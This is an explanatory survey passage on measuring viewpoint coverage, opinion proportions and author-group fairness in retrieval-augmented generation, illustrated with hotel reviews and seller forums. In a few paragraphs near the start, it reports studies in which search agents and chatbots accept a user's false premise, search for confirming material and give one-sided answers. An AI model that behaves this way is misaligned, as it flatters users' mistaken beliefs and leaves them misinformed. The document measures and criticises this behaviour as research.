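More recent embedding models still favour articles that lean towards the asker's politics. Tang and colleagues found this with their generated pairs of political questions and with about 2,500 real questions from two Reddit forums, AskALiberal and AskConservatives. For the Reddit questions, two language models had to agree on the poster's politics from the body of the post, and the retrievers received only the title. All six retrievers again returned articles that leaned towards the poster's side. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap in lean between articles returned for liberals and for conservatives was between 0.07 and 0.20, compared with at most 0.045 for the generated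 pairs.

Much of that increase could come from the study's design. The Reddit figures count only articles that two language models labeled relevant, and most top-ten lists had none, so a few articles can change the result substantially. Liberals and conservatives also ask about different things. After Tang and colleagues controlled for vocabulary, the gap was no longer statistically significant for two of the five embedding models, BGE and Qwen3.

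Coverage remains low in newer tests as well, at least for broad questions. Song, Kim and Kim (2026), in *MULTI3IR*, collected questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and listed the "perspectives" that a full answer would need. These are mostly different parts of an answer rather than opposing opinions. For "Why are so few foods blue?", one perspective concerns the rarity of blue pigments in nature and another how people perceive blue food. Three recent retrievers searched about a million texts and images. The best of them covered 28.8% of the perspectives in its top ten, counting only documents already marked as correct, or 39.5% when a language model judged the documents instead. (This is recall of viewpoints, so its resemblance to the 39.5% for BERDS is a coincidence.)

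Song and colleagues then gave the retrievers each perspective as a separate query and merged the results. Coverage in the top ten rose to between 44% and 57% by the stricter count. The retrievers could therefore find more of the documents, but the original question's embedding was not close enough to them. A question has only one embedding, which can't be near all the documents that answer the question if they are scattered. One retriever's top 100 covered 70% of the perspectives when the correct documents were close together, but only 29% when they were far apart.

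This problem is likely to affect some hotel questions more than others. Reviews that call the rooms quiet and reviews that call them noisy are probably similar, so one question about noise can retrieve both. "What do guests think of this hotel?" may not retrieve both complaints about narrow lifts and reviews of the breakfast, because they may differ too much. Song and colleagues' results on part of BERDS fit this pattern, since the retrievers found between 65% and 89% of the opposing views in the top ten results. Those scores aren't comparable with Chen and Choi's, because Song and colleagues count each view separately and use a collection with correct documents already marked.

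Many AI systems now search in several steps. A language model writes a query, reads the results and chooses the next query. This gives it a chance to look for opposing views, but it can also make the results more one-sided by searching for what the user already believes. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with small sets of documents about fictional people and events. The user suggested a wrong answer in some trials and no answer in others. They recorded whether the agent's searches returned at least one document supporting the right answer.

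With the wrong suggestion, that share fell by 55.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by 41 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-Next and changed by two points or less for the other six models. The documents and the search tool were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the agents searched. Three of those six models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, still became 15 to 22 points less accurate, so the evidence appeared in their results but did not lead them to the right answer.

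These tests used factual questions and a keyword search, and nobody has shown that the same models would miss opinions in the same way. Still, the variation between models is a reason not to assume that all search agents share one bias. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a similar failure outside the laboratory, in which chatbots accept a false premise about the news and then look for material consistent with it. GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting them, accepted 20%.

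For questions of opinion, the closest evidence is about the finished answers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research agents on debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. This is MRecall with two viewpoints, applied to the answer instead of the documents. The rate of one-sided answers was 54.7% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 63.1% for YouChat's and 94.8% for Copilot's. An agent might have retrieved both sides and written about only one, so these rates don't measure how often retrieval was at fault.

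### Full coverage with the wrong proportions

MRecall is 1 whether the top ten has nine satisfied reviews and one complaint about noise, one satisfied review and nine complaints, or the hotel's actual split of six to four, because it records whether each view appears, not how often. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of distributional divergence, which compares the retrieved shares with target shares.

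Coverage is also too easy a test to be informative when the views are common. Ten random reviews of this hotel would almost always include both praise and complaints about noise, so a system could pass on nearly every search and still return the two views in badly wrong proportions.

Full coverage sometimes requires the wrong proportions. Suppose guests hold five views, one of which accounts for 80% of the reviews and the others for 5% each. If each review expresses one view, a top five with an MRecall of 1 has to include exactly one review for each view. The common view's share drops from 80% to 20%, and each rare view's share rises from 5% to 20%. These results may suit someone listing things to fix, but they're a poor guide to what most guests think.

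The score also depends on the list of viewpoints. Most BERDS questions have only two, one for and one against. Chen and Choi acknowledge that finer distinctions are possible, such as different reasons for the same position. For example, a set of reviews could cover both answers to "Is this a good hotel?" without mentioning the lifts, and if the lifts aren't on the list, omitting them won't affect the score.

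Thakur and colleagues had a panel of language models assess answers written from different sets of documents. One method chose documents to cover the range of opinion, and another chose them to match a target distribution. The second method led by 8 percentage points on proportion (how well the answers reflected how common each view was), but the two were about equal on coverage (whether the answers mentioned every perspective).

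## Are opinions retrieved in the right proportions?

Coverage can also guide the selection of documents. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, trained a model to pick documents one at a time, ranking each by how many viewpoints it would add to those already covered. Once the model has picked one guest's complaint about noise, a second noise complaint adds no new viewpoint, however many guests complained.

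Measuring proportions takes two lists of shares. One is the distribution of retrieved opinions, which comes from labelling each of the k documents with an opinion s and counting:

$$Q(s) = \frac{\text{number of retrieved documents with opinion } s}{k}$$

The other is the target distribution, P. A distributional divergence measures the difference between the two as a single number, which is 0 when they are identical.

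### Comparing two sets of shares

Suppose 25% of a hotel's reviews are negative, 25% are neutral and 50% are positive. Two systems each retrieve 20 reviews, and each returns 15 positive ones instead of the ten that would match the hotel's proportions. The first system's set, A, contains no negative reviews, and the second's, B, contains no neutral ones.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
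| Target | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Set A | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Set B | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Most people would call set A worse, because its readers never hear from an unhappy guest.

Research on recommender systems has mostly used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence for this kind of comparison, partly because it reacts to small differences, as *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) explains:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_s P(s)\,\ln\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

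For set A, the negative reviews contribute 0.25 × ln(0.25/0), which is infinite. KL divergence is also infinite for set B and for any other set that misses an opinion, whether 1% or 50% of guests hold it. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using an approximation of the retrieved shares that has no zeros, but the score then depends on the approximation. If set A is treated as having 0.1% negative reviews instead of none, with the positive share reduced to match, its KL divergence is 1.18. With 1%, it is 0.61.

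Swapping P and Q also keeps the result finite if the target comes from the collection, since a retrieved opinion can't be missing from the collection. KL still has no fixed maximum, however, which makes scores hard to compare. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, therefore turned to the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence when they had more than two viewpoints to compare. It measures how far each distribution lies from their average, M:

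$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

M is zero only where both distributions are zero, so the result is always finite. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.693 nats) with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some papers, such as *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), report the square root instead and call it the JS distance.

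Sets A and B both have a JS divergence of about 0.099 nats. In each set, one category fell from 25% of the reviews to zero and another rose from 50% to 75%. JS divergence doesn't depend on which categories are next to each other.

The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) adds that information. It is the smallest total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the reviews costs the size of the share times the distance it travels. On an ordered scale with m equally spaced steps, there is a short way to compute it:

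$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \bigl|F_P(s_i) - F_Q(s_i)\bigr|\,\Delta s$$

F(s_i) is the cumulative share of reviews at step s_i or below, and Δs is the spacing between steps. The formula works because the gap between the cumulative shares at any point equals the share of reviews that must cross that point.

| | Negative | Negative or neutral | W1 with spacing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25% | 50% | |
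| Set A | 0% | 25% | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Set B | 25% | 25% | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

Set A scores twice as badly because a quarter of its reviews would have to move two steps to match the target, compared with one step in set B. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses W1 for the same reason when comparing language models with opinion surveys, whose answers often run from "A great deal" to "Not at all".

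Another reason Agrawal and colleagues give for preferring Wasserstein distances to KL and JS is that they remain well defined when two distributions don't overlap. JS is also well defined in that case, but it stays at its maximum however far apart the opinions are. If every review in the collection is mildly positive, a set of mildly negative reviews gets the same JS score as a set of furious ones.

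W1 makes sense only if the opinions have an order. Complaints about noise, breakfast and lifts have no natural order, so any distances between them would be arbitrary. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recommends total variation here, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. This equals the share of reviews that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. It is 25% for both set A and set B.

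### The scale from −30 to +30

Agrawal et al. and Thakur et al. score sentiment on the same seven-step scale. A language model reads each document and labels its sentiment towards the subject as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and its intensity as low, medium or high. Positive documents score +10, +20 or +30 depending on intensity, negative ones score −10, −20 or −30, and neutral and mixed ones score 0.

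On this scale, W1 runs from 0 to 60. A W1 of 10 means that the reviews would have to move one step on average. Papers that use other scales often divide W1 by its maximum, so their numbers have to be multiplied by that maximum before they can be compared with these. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, divides by 9 because its survey answers run from 1 to 10.

The equal spacing is an assumption, and it affects the results. Suppose 60% of guests are mildly positive (+10) and 40% are mildly negative (−10). A retrieved set with 90% at +10 and 10% at −10 cuts the share of complaints from 40% to 10%, and its W1 is 6. A second set keeps the 60/40 split, but all its positive reviews are ecstatic (+30), so its W1 is 12. Someone who mainly wants to know how many guests complained would prefer the second set, even though its W1 is twice as high. The step from mild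 praise to mild criticism probably matters more to readers than the step from delighted to ecstatic. An operator could widen the first step, but would have to justify the new spacing.

Agrawal and colleagues define a whole family of Wasserstein distances, of which W1 is the simplest:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Bigl(\min_{\gamma} \sum_{s,t} \gamma(s,t)\,|s-t|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Here γ(s,t) is the share that moves from step s to step t, and the minimum is over all ways of turning P into Q. With p = 2 this is W2, which squares the distances and so gives long moves more weight. Suppose 90% of reviews are at +30 and 10% are at −30, and the system retrieves only reviews at +30. W1 is 6 and W2 is about 19. If instead all the reviews are at +30, but 60% of the retrieved ones are labelled +20, W1 is again 6 but W2 is 7.7. W2 is therefore better at detecting the loss of a small group with a very different opinion.

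Agrawal and colleagues use W2 in their theory but report W1 in their experiments. Thakur and colleagues chose W1 because it is quick to compute, and found that W2 ranked their methods in the same order on hotel reviews. When they used the same selection procedure to target low JS divergence instead of low W1, the resulting W1 was only about a tenth worse. Even this difference exaggerates the advantage of targeting W1, because a procedure that targets W1 should do better when it is also evaluated by W1.

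We shouldn't expect a small set of reviews to score exactly 0. If 60% of the reviews are at +20 and 40% are at −20, the W1 of ten reviews drawn at random will average about 4.8, and that of 20 reviews about 3.5. A retriever that scores 5 with ten reviews is doing about as well as chance, so a fair comparison should include the score of a random draw of the same size.

### Spread and direction

Agrawal and colleagues also use the standard deviation of the retrieved scores as a measure of coverage, and count a higher value as better. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their own average, and it takes no account of the target. Take the hotel where 60% of the reviews are at +10 and 40% are at −10:

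| Retrieved reviews | Standard deviation | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% at +10, 40% at −10 (the target) | 9.8 | 0 |
| 40% at +10, 60% at −10 | 9.8 | 4 |
| 50% at +30, 50% at −30 | 30 | 22 |

The last set gets the highest possible standard deviation by making mildly divided guests look like two hostile camps. The middle set turns the majority into a minority without changing the standard deviation at all. A retriever that returns only praise will have a low standard deviation, so a rise from there may well be an improvement, but only a comparison with the target can confirm it. (In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments W1 improved as well, so their conclusion doesn't rest on spread alone.)

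W1 measures how far a retrieved set is from the target split, but not which group the difference favours. If the target is 60% at +10 and 40% at −10, an 80/20 split, which favours the majority, and a 40/60 split, which favours the minority, both have a W1 of 4. So the high W1 that Thakur and colleagues measured for ordinary similarity search can't confirm their explanation that the majority gained places.

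An easy remedy is to report the average score of the retrieved set minus the average of the target, which is +4 for the 80/20 split and −4 for the 40/60 split. W1 is never smaller than the size of this difference, and the two are equal when all the movement is in the same direction. For the polarised set in the table, the difference in averages is −2 while W1 is 22, so almost all of the error is in the spread. A positive difference still means only that the retrieved opinions are more favourable on average than the target. On a seller forum where most people are complaining, that would be a gain for the minority. The simplest thing to publish is the full list of target and retrieved shares, from which readers can calculate all these numbers.

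In *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) built a signed measure of balance for web search. They labelled each result from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting), divided the labels by 3 and averaged them, so a score of 0 means the two sides balance. Ten results at −3 and ten at +3 would also score 0, despite having none in between, so they combined this measure with a second one that uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the shares of all seven labels with equal shares.

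They also repeated the calculation for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, giving more weight to early results because people pay more attention to them. Order can matter a great deal on a results page. Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, showed 257 people with strong opinions the same 40 results on a topic in more and less biased orders. W1 for all 40 results would be the same in every order. Agrawal and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues ignore order, which is reasonable when a language model receives the whole set.

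### Which target?

Whether a divergence is good or bad depends on what the retrieved shares are supposed to match. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that its own divergence scores are not good or bad in themselves. In the invented hotel example from earlier, 40% of the reviews complain of noise, but noise bothered only 20% of all guests. If a system retrieves eight reviews from satisfied guests and two complaints, the share of complaints matches the guests but is half that in the reviews.

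| Target | Satisfied / complaining | Share that would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews in the collection | 60% / 40% | 20% |
| A survey of all guests | 80% / 20% | 0% |
| Equal shares | 50% / 50% | 30% |
| Inverse shares | 40% / 60% | 40% |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues connect three of these choices for news recommenders with theories of democracy. In the participatory model, the news should reflect how common each opinion is in society. In the deliberative model, all opinions should get equal space so that citizens can weigh them, and in the critical model, opinions that usually get less space should get more. The researchers don't rank the models, and they leave the choice to each media company. They add that the balance has to hold only across all sets of recommendations together, not within each one. Balancing over many sets works for someone who reads the news every day but doesn't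 help someone who asks about a hotel once.

An opinion's share of the collection is the easiest target to estimate, and the best one for judging a retriever, since any gap beyond random error comes from retrieval. An operator can estimate it by labelling a sample of the documents. Thakur and colleagues found that estimates from 50 labelled documents on a subject were on average less than 3 points of W1 from the target based on all the documents, and estimates from 100 were less than 2 points away. But this share is based on the number of texts, so if one angry seller writes 30 posts about a fee, they count as 30 opinions unless someone groups the posts by author.

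A survey is a better guide to what guests think than a collection of reviews, because the people who choose to write reviews aren't typical. Survey results can also be used to correct the collection's shares. In the invented example, 20% of the bothered guests wrote a review (400 of 2,000), compared with 7.5% of the others (600 of 8,000). Dividing each group's review count by its writing rate gives 2,000 and 8,000, the true 20/80 split. The writing rates have to come from outside the collection, though, and weighting can't restore an opinion that nobody wrote down. Surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale, because some guests won't answer them.

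Star ratings are an alternative to a language model's labels, as they already exist and come from people. Thakur and colleagues used Yelp's ratings to build a second target for ten subjects, such as breakfast and the shuttle service. On average, it was 2.88 points of W1 from the target based on the model's labels. W1 obeys the triangle inequality, so at that distance a set 3 points from one target is at most 5.88 from the other. This is good evidence that the labels weren't wildly wrong, but it isn't evidence about guests who don't write reviews, because the ratings come from the same reviewers. A rating also covers the whole stay, so a guest who loved the hotel but hated the breakfast is counted as liking the breakfast.

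Draws and colleagues argue for equal shares of each viewpoint in web search, where one-sided results can shift people's opinions. They criticise earlier measures for assuming that the top results should match the overall proportions. Their argument is strongest when someone is deciding what they think about an issue such as school uniforms and needs the best arguments on each side, however many people make them. It is weak when someone asks what guests think of a hotel, because equal shares would give the same answer for every hotel.

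Equal shares also depend on how the analyst categorizes the opinions. With two categories, satisfied guests and noise complaints, the complaints get half the places. If the analyst splits the complaints into traffic, thin walls and the bar downstairs, complaints get three quarters. A proportional target for complaints stays at 40% in total however finely the analyst divides them.

Thakur and colleagues gave their panel of language models two criteria, proportion and coverage, that reflect the same disagreement. Under the proportion criterion, an answer that gives a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority counts as misleading.

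Any target can also go out of date. Suppose the hotel replaced its windows last year, and all 400 noise complaints are older than that. A system that matches the proportions of the whole collection would still fill four of its ten places with complaints about a problem that no longer exists. Using only the past year's reviews would solve this, but if there are just 100 of them, the margin of error on a 40% share is about ten percentage points either way. Agrawal and colleagues treat opinions as fixed and leave changes in opinion to future work, though they note that a new policy on a seller forum can cause a backlash that later fades. An operator can at least record the period the target covers and compare recent opinion with older opinion.

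### When the labels don't fit

A single scale from bad to good can give different opinions the same score. On Thakur and colleagues' scale, zero covers both guests with no strong feelings and guests who loved the staff but couldn't sleep. They report that mixed reviews made up only 4% to 8% of the labels. "Neutral" is just as broad in research on web search, where Draws and colleagues noted in 2020 that it can mean a text with no opinion, a balanced overview or something irrelevant. Irrelevant texts are the biggest problem for a divergence measure, because ten reviews of the wrong hotel can match the target proportions perfectly.

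People can also hold the same position for different reasons. One person may support school uniforms because pupils like them, and another because uniforms improve grades. In their 2023 paper, Draws and colleagues added seven kinds of reason to the scale, such as moral, economic and practical ones.

Measuring each issue on its own scale would be an improvement, but it can miss how opinions combine. Suppose half of a hotel's guests like the price and hate the noise, while the other half think the reverse. A retrieved set in which half the guests like both and half hate both would match the target on each scale, even though no guest in the collection holds either combination of opinions. The general Wasserstein formula can handle several scales at once if |s − t| becomes a distance between points in several dimensions. However, the shortcut with cumulative shares then no longer works, and the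 person defining the distance has to choose how to weight a step of noise against a step of price.

Labelling errors are another problem, especially for rare opinions. Suppose a language model misses an opinion in 5% of the texts that express it and wrongly finds it in 5% of the texts that don't. An opinion held by 40% of guests would then appear to be held by 41%, but one held by 5% would appear to be held by 9.5%, and half the texts labelled with it wouldn't express it. If a system retrieves one of those mislabelled texts to represent the minority, it appears to meet its target, but the reader learns nothing about the minority's opinion from it.

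On Yelp, the labels matched the star ratings on whether a review was positive, neutral or negative in 81.3% of cases. Some of the mismatches must be real differences between a reviewer's opinion of the whole stay and of one part of it. People find such labelling hard too. The three annotators in Agrawal and colleagues' study agreed 80.6% of the time on 129 forum posts. Since the same labels usually define both the target and the retrieved shares, a consistent mistake may not show up in the score. If the model labels all sarcasm as praise, W1 may be 0 even when the answer leaves out everyone who was being sarcastic.

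### Fringe views and false balance

Agrawal and colleagues say they aim to represent each view in proportion to how common it is, not to amplify all views equally. This is their reply to the objection that a system built to preserve minority opinions will give cranks a platform or make a settled question look open. If 3% of posts promote a conspiracy theory, the target is 3%. Equal shares between two sides would give the theory 50%, so the objection about false balance applies mainly to equal shares.

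The reply works if the shares of opinion in the collection are accurate and the question is about opinion, but neither is guaranteed. A small, motivated group can post enough to look like a large one, and retrieval that matches those shares will then overrepresent the group too.

Retrieving claims in the right proportions also doesn't make them true. Suppose 30% of the posts on a parents' forum say that vaccines cause autism. Three such posts out of ten would be an accurate sample for somebody who asks what parents on the forum believe, but the same three posts would be false evidence for somebody who asks whether vaccines are safe. The system should use medical research to answer the safety question. Draws and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing topics that science can't settle (atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms), but a company can't choose what people ask its search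 tool.

Thakur and colleagues suggest a safety filter that would remove harmful opinions from both the target and the pool of documents before the system matches the two. This keeps the harmful posts out of the answer, but the measure cannot detect their removal. If the filter deletes 10% of the posts, the proportions are calculated from the remaining 90%, so W1 can be 0 even if the deleted posts should have been kept. Agrawal and colleagues warn against this kind of opaque filtering, which they say makes bias "invisible rather than absent". Publishing the number of posts removed, and the reason, would address most of that concern.

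Matching proportions can also exclude minority opinions when the retrieved set is small. With two opinions and ten places, including no minority texts comes closer to the target than including one whenever the minority's share is below 5%. A system that matches proportions as closely as possible will therefore always leave such an opinion out, whatever its merits. It would exclude the 3% who believe in the conspiracy, but also the 4% of a hotel's reviews that say the lifts are too narrow for a wheelchair.

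## How is fairness across author groups measured?

Ten retrieved hotel reviews can have exactly the same split between satisfied and complaining guests as the full collection, yet include no one from abroad. To detect this, an operator has to know something about who wrote each review, and then compare the authors in the retrieved set with those in the collection.

One reason to measure fairness by author group is that groups often hold different opinions, so readers may miss something when a group is absent. The other is fairness to the authors themselves. Singh and Joachims (2018) argue in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* that varied search results serve the reader, while fairness gives rights to the people or things being ranked. On that view, a seller whose posts never reach anyone has lost something even if the system quotes another seller with the same opinion. The platform can lose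 too, since people who can't reach an audience on one platform may take their work to another, as Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2020) note in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*.

### Authors, subjects and users

Much of the research on fairness in RAG groups documents by the people or places they describe, or groups the questions and the people asking them, rather than grouping documents by author. A man can write a biography of a woman, so a system that retrieves many biographies of women may still retrieve very little written by women.

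The change appears in TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Biega and colleagues ran its 2019 fairness test on academic papers and grouped the authors, first by the economic level of the country they worked in and then by how often other researchers cited them. For the 2022 test, which used Wikipedia, Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, grouped articles mainly by the region they concerned and, for biographies, by the gender of the person described.

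Later RAG studies that reuse the 2022 data also define groups the same way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, asked models which of two Wikipedia subjects was relevant to a topic and counted how often the models chose the woman over the man, or the non-European subject over the European one. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also measured the gender of the people offered as answers. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, grouped both documents and questions by features such as an article's popularity, and tested whether answers were more accurate for some groups of questions. The dialect tests by Tang and colleagues, described earlier, concerned the people asking the questions.

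Some studies do group authors, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their sellers. *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (2026) found that AI search engines cited prominent paid promoters of blockchain projects significantly more than less prominent ones. The measures below work for any kind of group, but a result about subjects or users isn't evidence about authors.

### Counting the groups

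Suppose four groups of sellers, A to D, wrote 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the posts on a forum. Let c_g be group g's share of the collection, r_g its share of the k retrieved posts, and G the number of groups. Three simple measures are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of groups with } r_g > 0}{G}$$

$$\text{proportional gap} = \tfrac12\sum_g |r_g - c_g| \qquad \text{equal-share gap} = \tfrac12\sum_g \Bigl|r_g - \tfrac1G\Bigr|$$

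Both gaps are total variation distances, applied to authors instead of opinions.

| Posts retrieved from A / B / C / D | Coverage | Proportional gap | Equal-share gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 100% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 10 / 7 / 3 / 0 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 10 / 6 / 3 / 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

The first row has perfect coverage, although group A wrote 85% of the posts. Its proportional gap is 35 percentage points, which is half the sum of the differences (35, 25, 10 and 0). The second row is almost exactly proportional but leaves out group D. Someone who reported only coverage would therefore prefer the first row, even though the second has the smaller proportional gap.

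As with opinions, chance affects these measures. Random draws of twenty posts from this forum would average 90% coverage and a proportional gap of about 0.13, and 36% of them would include no posts from group D. A gap of 0.35 is therefore much worse than chance, while a gap of 0.05 is better than most random draws.

One retrieved set is therefore weak evidence about a system. A better test is to average r_g − c_g for each group over many questions, keeping the sign so that random errors cancel. But averaging across topics can also cancel real differences. Park and colleagues found that one system favoured men in questions about actors and filmmakers and women in questions about human rights. Averaged over nine topics, the signed gap was −0.0004, which looks almost neutral, but the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, was 0.0175. On a seller forum, gaps would cancel in the same way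 if new sellers were over-represented in answers about fees and under-represented in answers about shipping. Averaging within each topic first avoids this problem, as long as each topic has enough questions for the random errors to shrink.

Coverage also depends on how finely the analyst divides the authors. Twenty posts can cover three regions but not 30. Agrawal and colleagues calculate what they call demographic coverage separately for each trait, which at least keeps a trait with many categories from outweighing the others. One of their three "demographic" traits is the type of evidence in a post (personal, anecdotal or based on data), which describes the text rather than its author.

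### Groups defined by more than one trait

A retrieved set can be balanced on each trait separately and still omit a combination of traits. Suppose a forum's posts come in equal shares from new domestic, new foreign, established domestic and established foreign sellers. A system that retrieves ten posts from new domestic sellers and ten from established foreign ones matches the forum's split by experience and by location. But it retrieves nothing from new foreign sellers, who wrote a quarter of the posts.

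Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, designed a measure for this:

$$\mathrm{MPR}(\mathcal C, R, Q) = \sup_{c \in \mathcal C}\left|\frac1k\sum_{x\in R}c(x) - \mathbb E_Q[c(X)]\right|$$

R is the retrieved set, and each function c stands for one group. If c(x) is 1 when the author belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, the first term is the group's share of the retrieved documents and the second is its share of a reference population Q. The measure is the largest gap between these two shares for any group in the list 𝒞. (Oesterling and colleagues usually code membership as 1 and −1, which doubles every gap.) The forum example scores 0 when the list contains only "new" and "domestic", and 0.25 when "new and foreign" is added.

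Their own experiments used photographs, so the groups were made up of the people shown. For each of ten occupations, an ordinary similarity search retrieved 50 faces from one dataset. On average, 32% of the faces were women and 24% were Indian, but only 2.8% were Indian women. If gender and ethnicity had been unrelated in the results, the figure would have been close to 8%.

The reference population Q can be the collection itself or another population, such as all registered sellers or a census. Oesterling and colleagues warn that any bias in Q carries over into the results, and they recommend that the people affected help choose Q.

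Combining traits quickly produces more groups than a small set of posts can cover. Four revenue bands, four levels of experience and five regions make 80 groups, so a set of 20 posts has to miss at least 60 of them. When Ekstrand and colleagues combined all the categories in their Wikipedia data, they got more than 11 million combinations. A measure that reports the largest gap among so many groups will also tend to pick out whichever group fared worst by chance. Oesterling and colleagues prove that a richer list of groups needs a larger reference sample, and suggest limiting the list, for example to pairs of traits. For a set of 20 posts, it probably makes sense to measure only a handful of combinations, chosen in advance.

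The choice of trait matters even when authors are grouped by only one. When Biega and colleagues ranked the submitted systems by fairness, the order changed depending on whether they grouped authors by country or by citations. So an operator who has checked fairness across regions has learned little about fairness between new and established sellers.

### Whether the order of documents should count

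Because people look most at the top of a results page, Singh and Joachims measure exposure, the attention a document gets from its position. If a system puts document d_i at position j with probability P_ij, and position j gets attention v_j, then

$$\text{Exposure}(d_i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

A group's exposure share is the sum for its documents divided by the sum for all of them. The attention formula is a common convention called a logarithmic discount. It gives the first four positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. Suppose a system returns four posts in the order A, A, B, B. Group A's share is

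$$\frac{1 + 0.63}{1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43} \approx 64\%,$$

although each group wrote half the posts. The order A, B, B, A brings group A down to 56%, and no fixed order gives exactly 50%. Showing A, A, B, B half the time and B, B, A, A the other half does, on average, which is why Singh and Joachims work with probabilities.

"Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" shows why exposure matters with an example of six job applicants. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first and gives them about 1.8 times as much exposure as the women, although the men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher.

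They consider two main standards of fairness. The first, called demographic parity, gives each group's documents the same average exposure, so a group with 30% of the candidate documents gets 30% of the exposure rather than an equal share. This standard ignores relevance, so it would require the same mixture of rankings as before even if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The second standard makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. However, the relevance scores may themselves be biased, because, as the tests of writing style showed, a similarity score can reflect how a post is written as well as what it is about.

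A language model, by contrast, receives all k documents at once and nothing below them. *Towards Fair RAG* (2024) therefore gives each of the top k the same weight and everything else zero, as do Dehghan and McDonald. Under that assumption, the order A, A, B, B gives each group 50% of the weight. Biega and colleagues assumed a third kind of reader, who may give up after any document and usually stops after finding a relevant one. With their settings and four relevant documents, group A would get 98% of the weight. The same ranking of four posts can thus count as perfectly fair or almost completely one-sided, depending on the assumed reader.

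Tests of models support neither equal weights nor a fixed logarithmic curve. *BERAG* (2026) moved the document containing the answer to different places in a list of 20, for 256 questions about images. Qwen2-VL did badly when the document was between fifth and twelfth. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, did better overall but still strongly favoured a document in the first four places. *Lost at the End* (2026) cites earlier work in which the direction of the bias varied between model families.

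Some of the influence attributed to a document's position may also come from its content. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), models relied more on the first documents when these were in ranked order, with the ranking mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the documents, the models relied on all positions about equally, though the short prompts may have contributed to this.

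All this evidence comes from questions with a right answer, where one document is often enough. A summary of opinion has to draw on many documents, so the effect of position could be smaller or larger. An operator can measure it by giving a model the same 20 posts in several random orders and recording which posts appear in each answer. Without such a test, it makes more sense to weight all positions equally for a language model and keep the logarithmic discount for lists that people read.

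### Whether a group's own opinions survive

All the measures so far count authors without looking at what they wrote. Suppose new and established sellers as groups each write half the posts about a fee, and 90% of established sellers' posts support it while 90% of new sellers' posts oppose it. If the system retrieves posts from five established sellers who oppose the fee and five new sellers who support it, coverage is 100%, the group shares are exact, and even the overall split of opinion matches the true 50/50. But a reader who compares the two groups will wrongly conclude that most established sellers oppose the fee and most new sellers support it.

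A less contrived failure occurs when a group's only post is untypical of the group, which can happen to groups B, C and D in the 17/1/1/1 set. If 80% of each group's posts oppose the fee and 20% support it, and each group's post is drawn at random, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three posts supports the fee.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a measure that looks inside each group:

$$\Delta_g = W_2(P_g, Q_g), \qquad \text{worst-group gap} = \max_g \Delta_g$$

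P_g is the distribution of opinions among group g's documents in the collection, and Q_g is the distribution among its retrieved documents. W₂ is the version of the Wasserstein distance that squares the length of each move. Because the measure takes the maximum across groups, a system can't make up for misrepresenting one group by representing the others well. The measure would detect the reversal in the fee example. If support is +10 and opposition is −10, the simpler W₁ is 18 for both groups, out of a possible 20.

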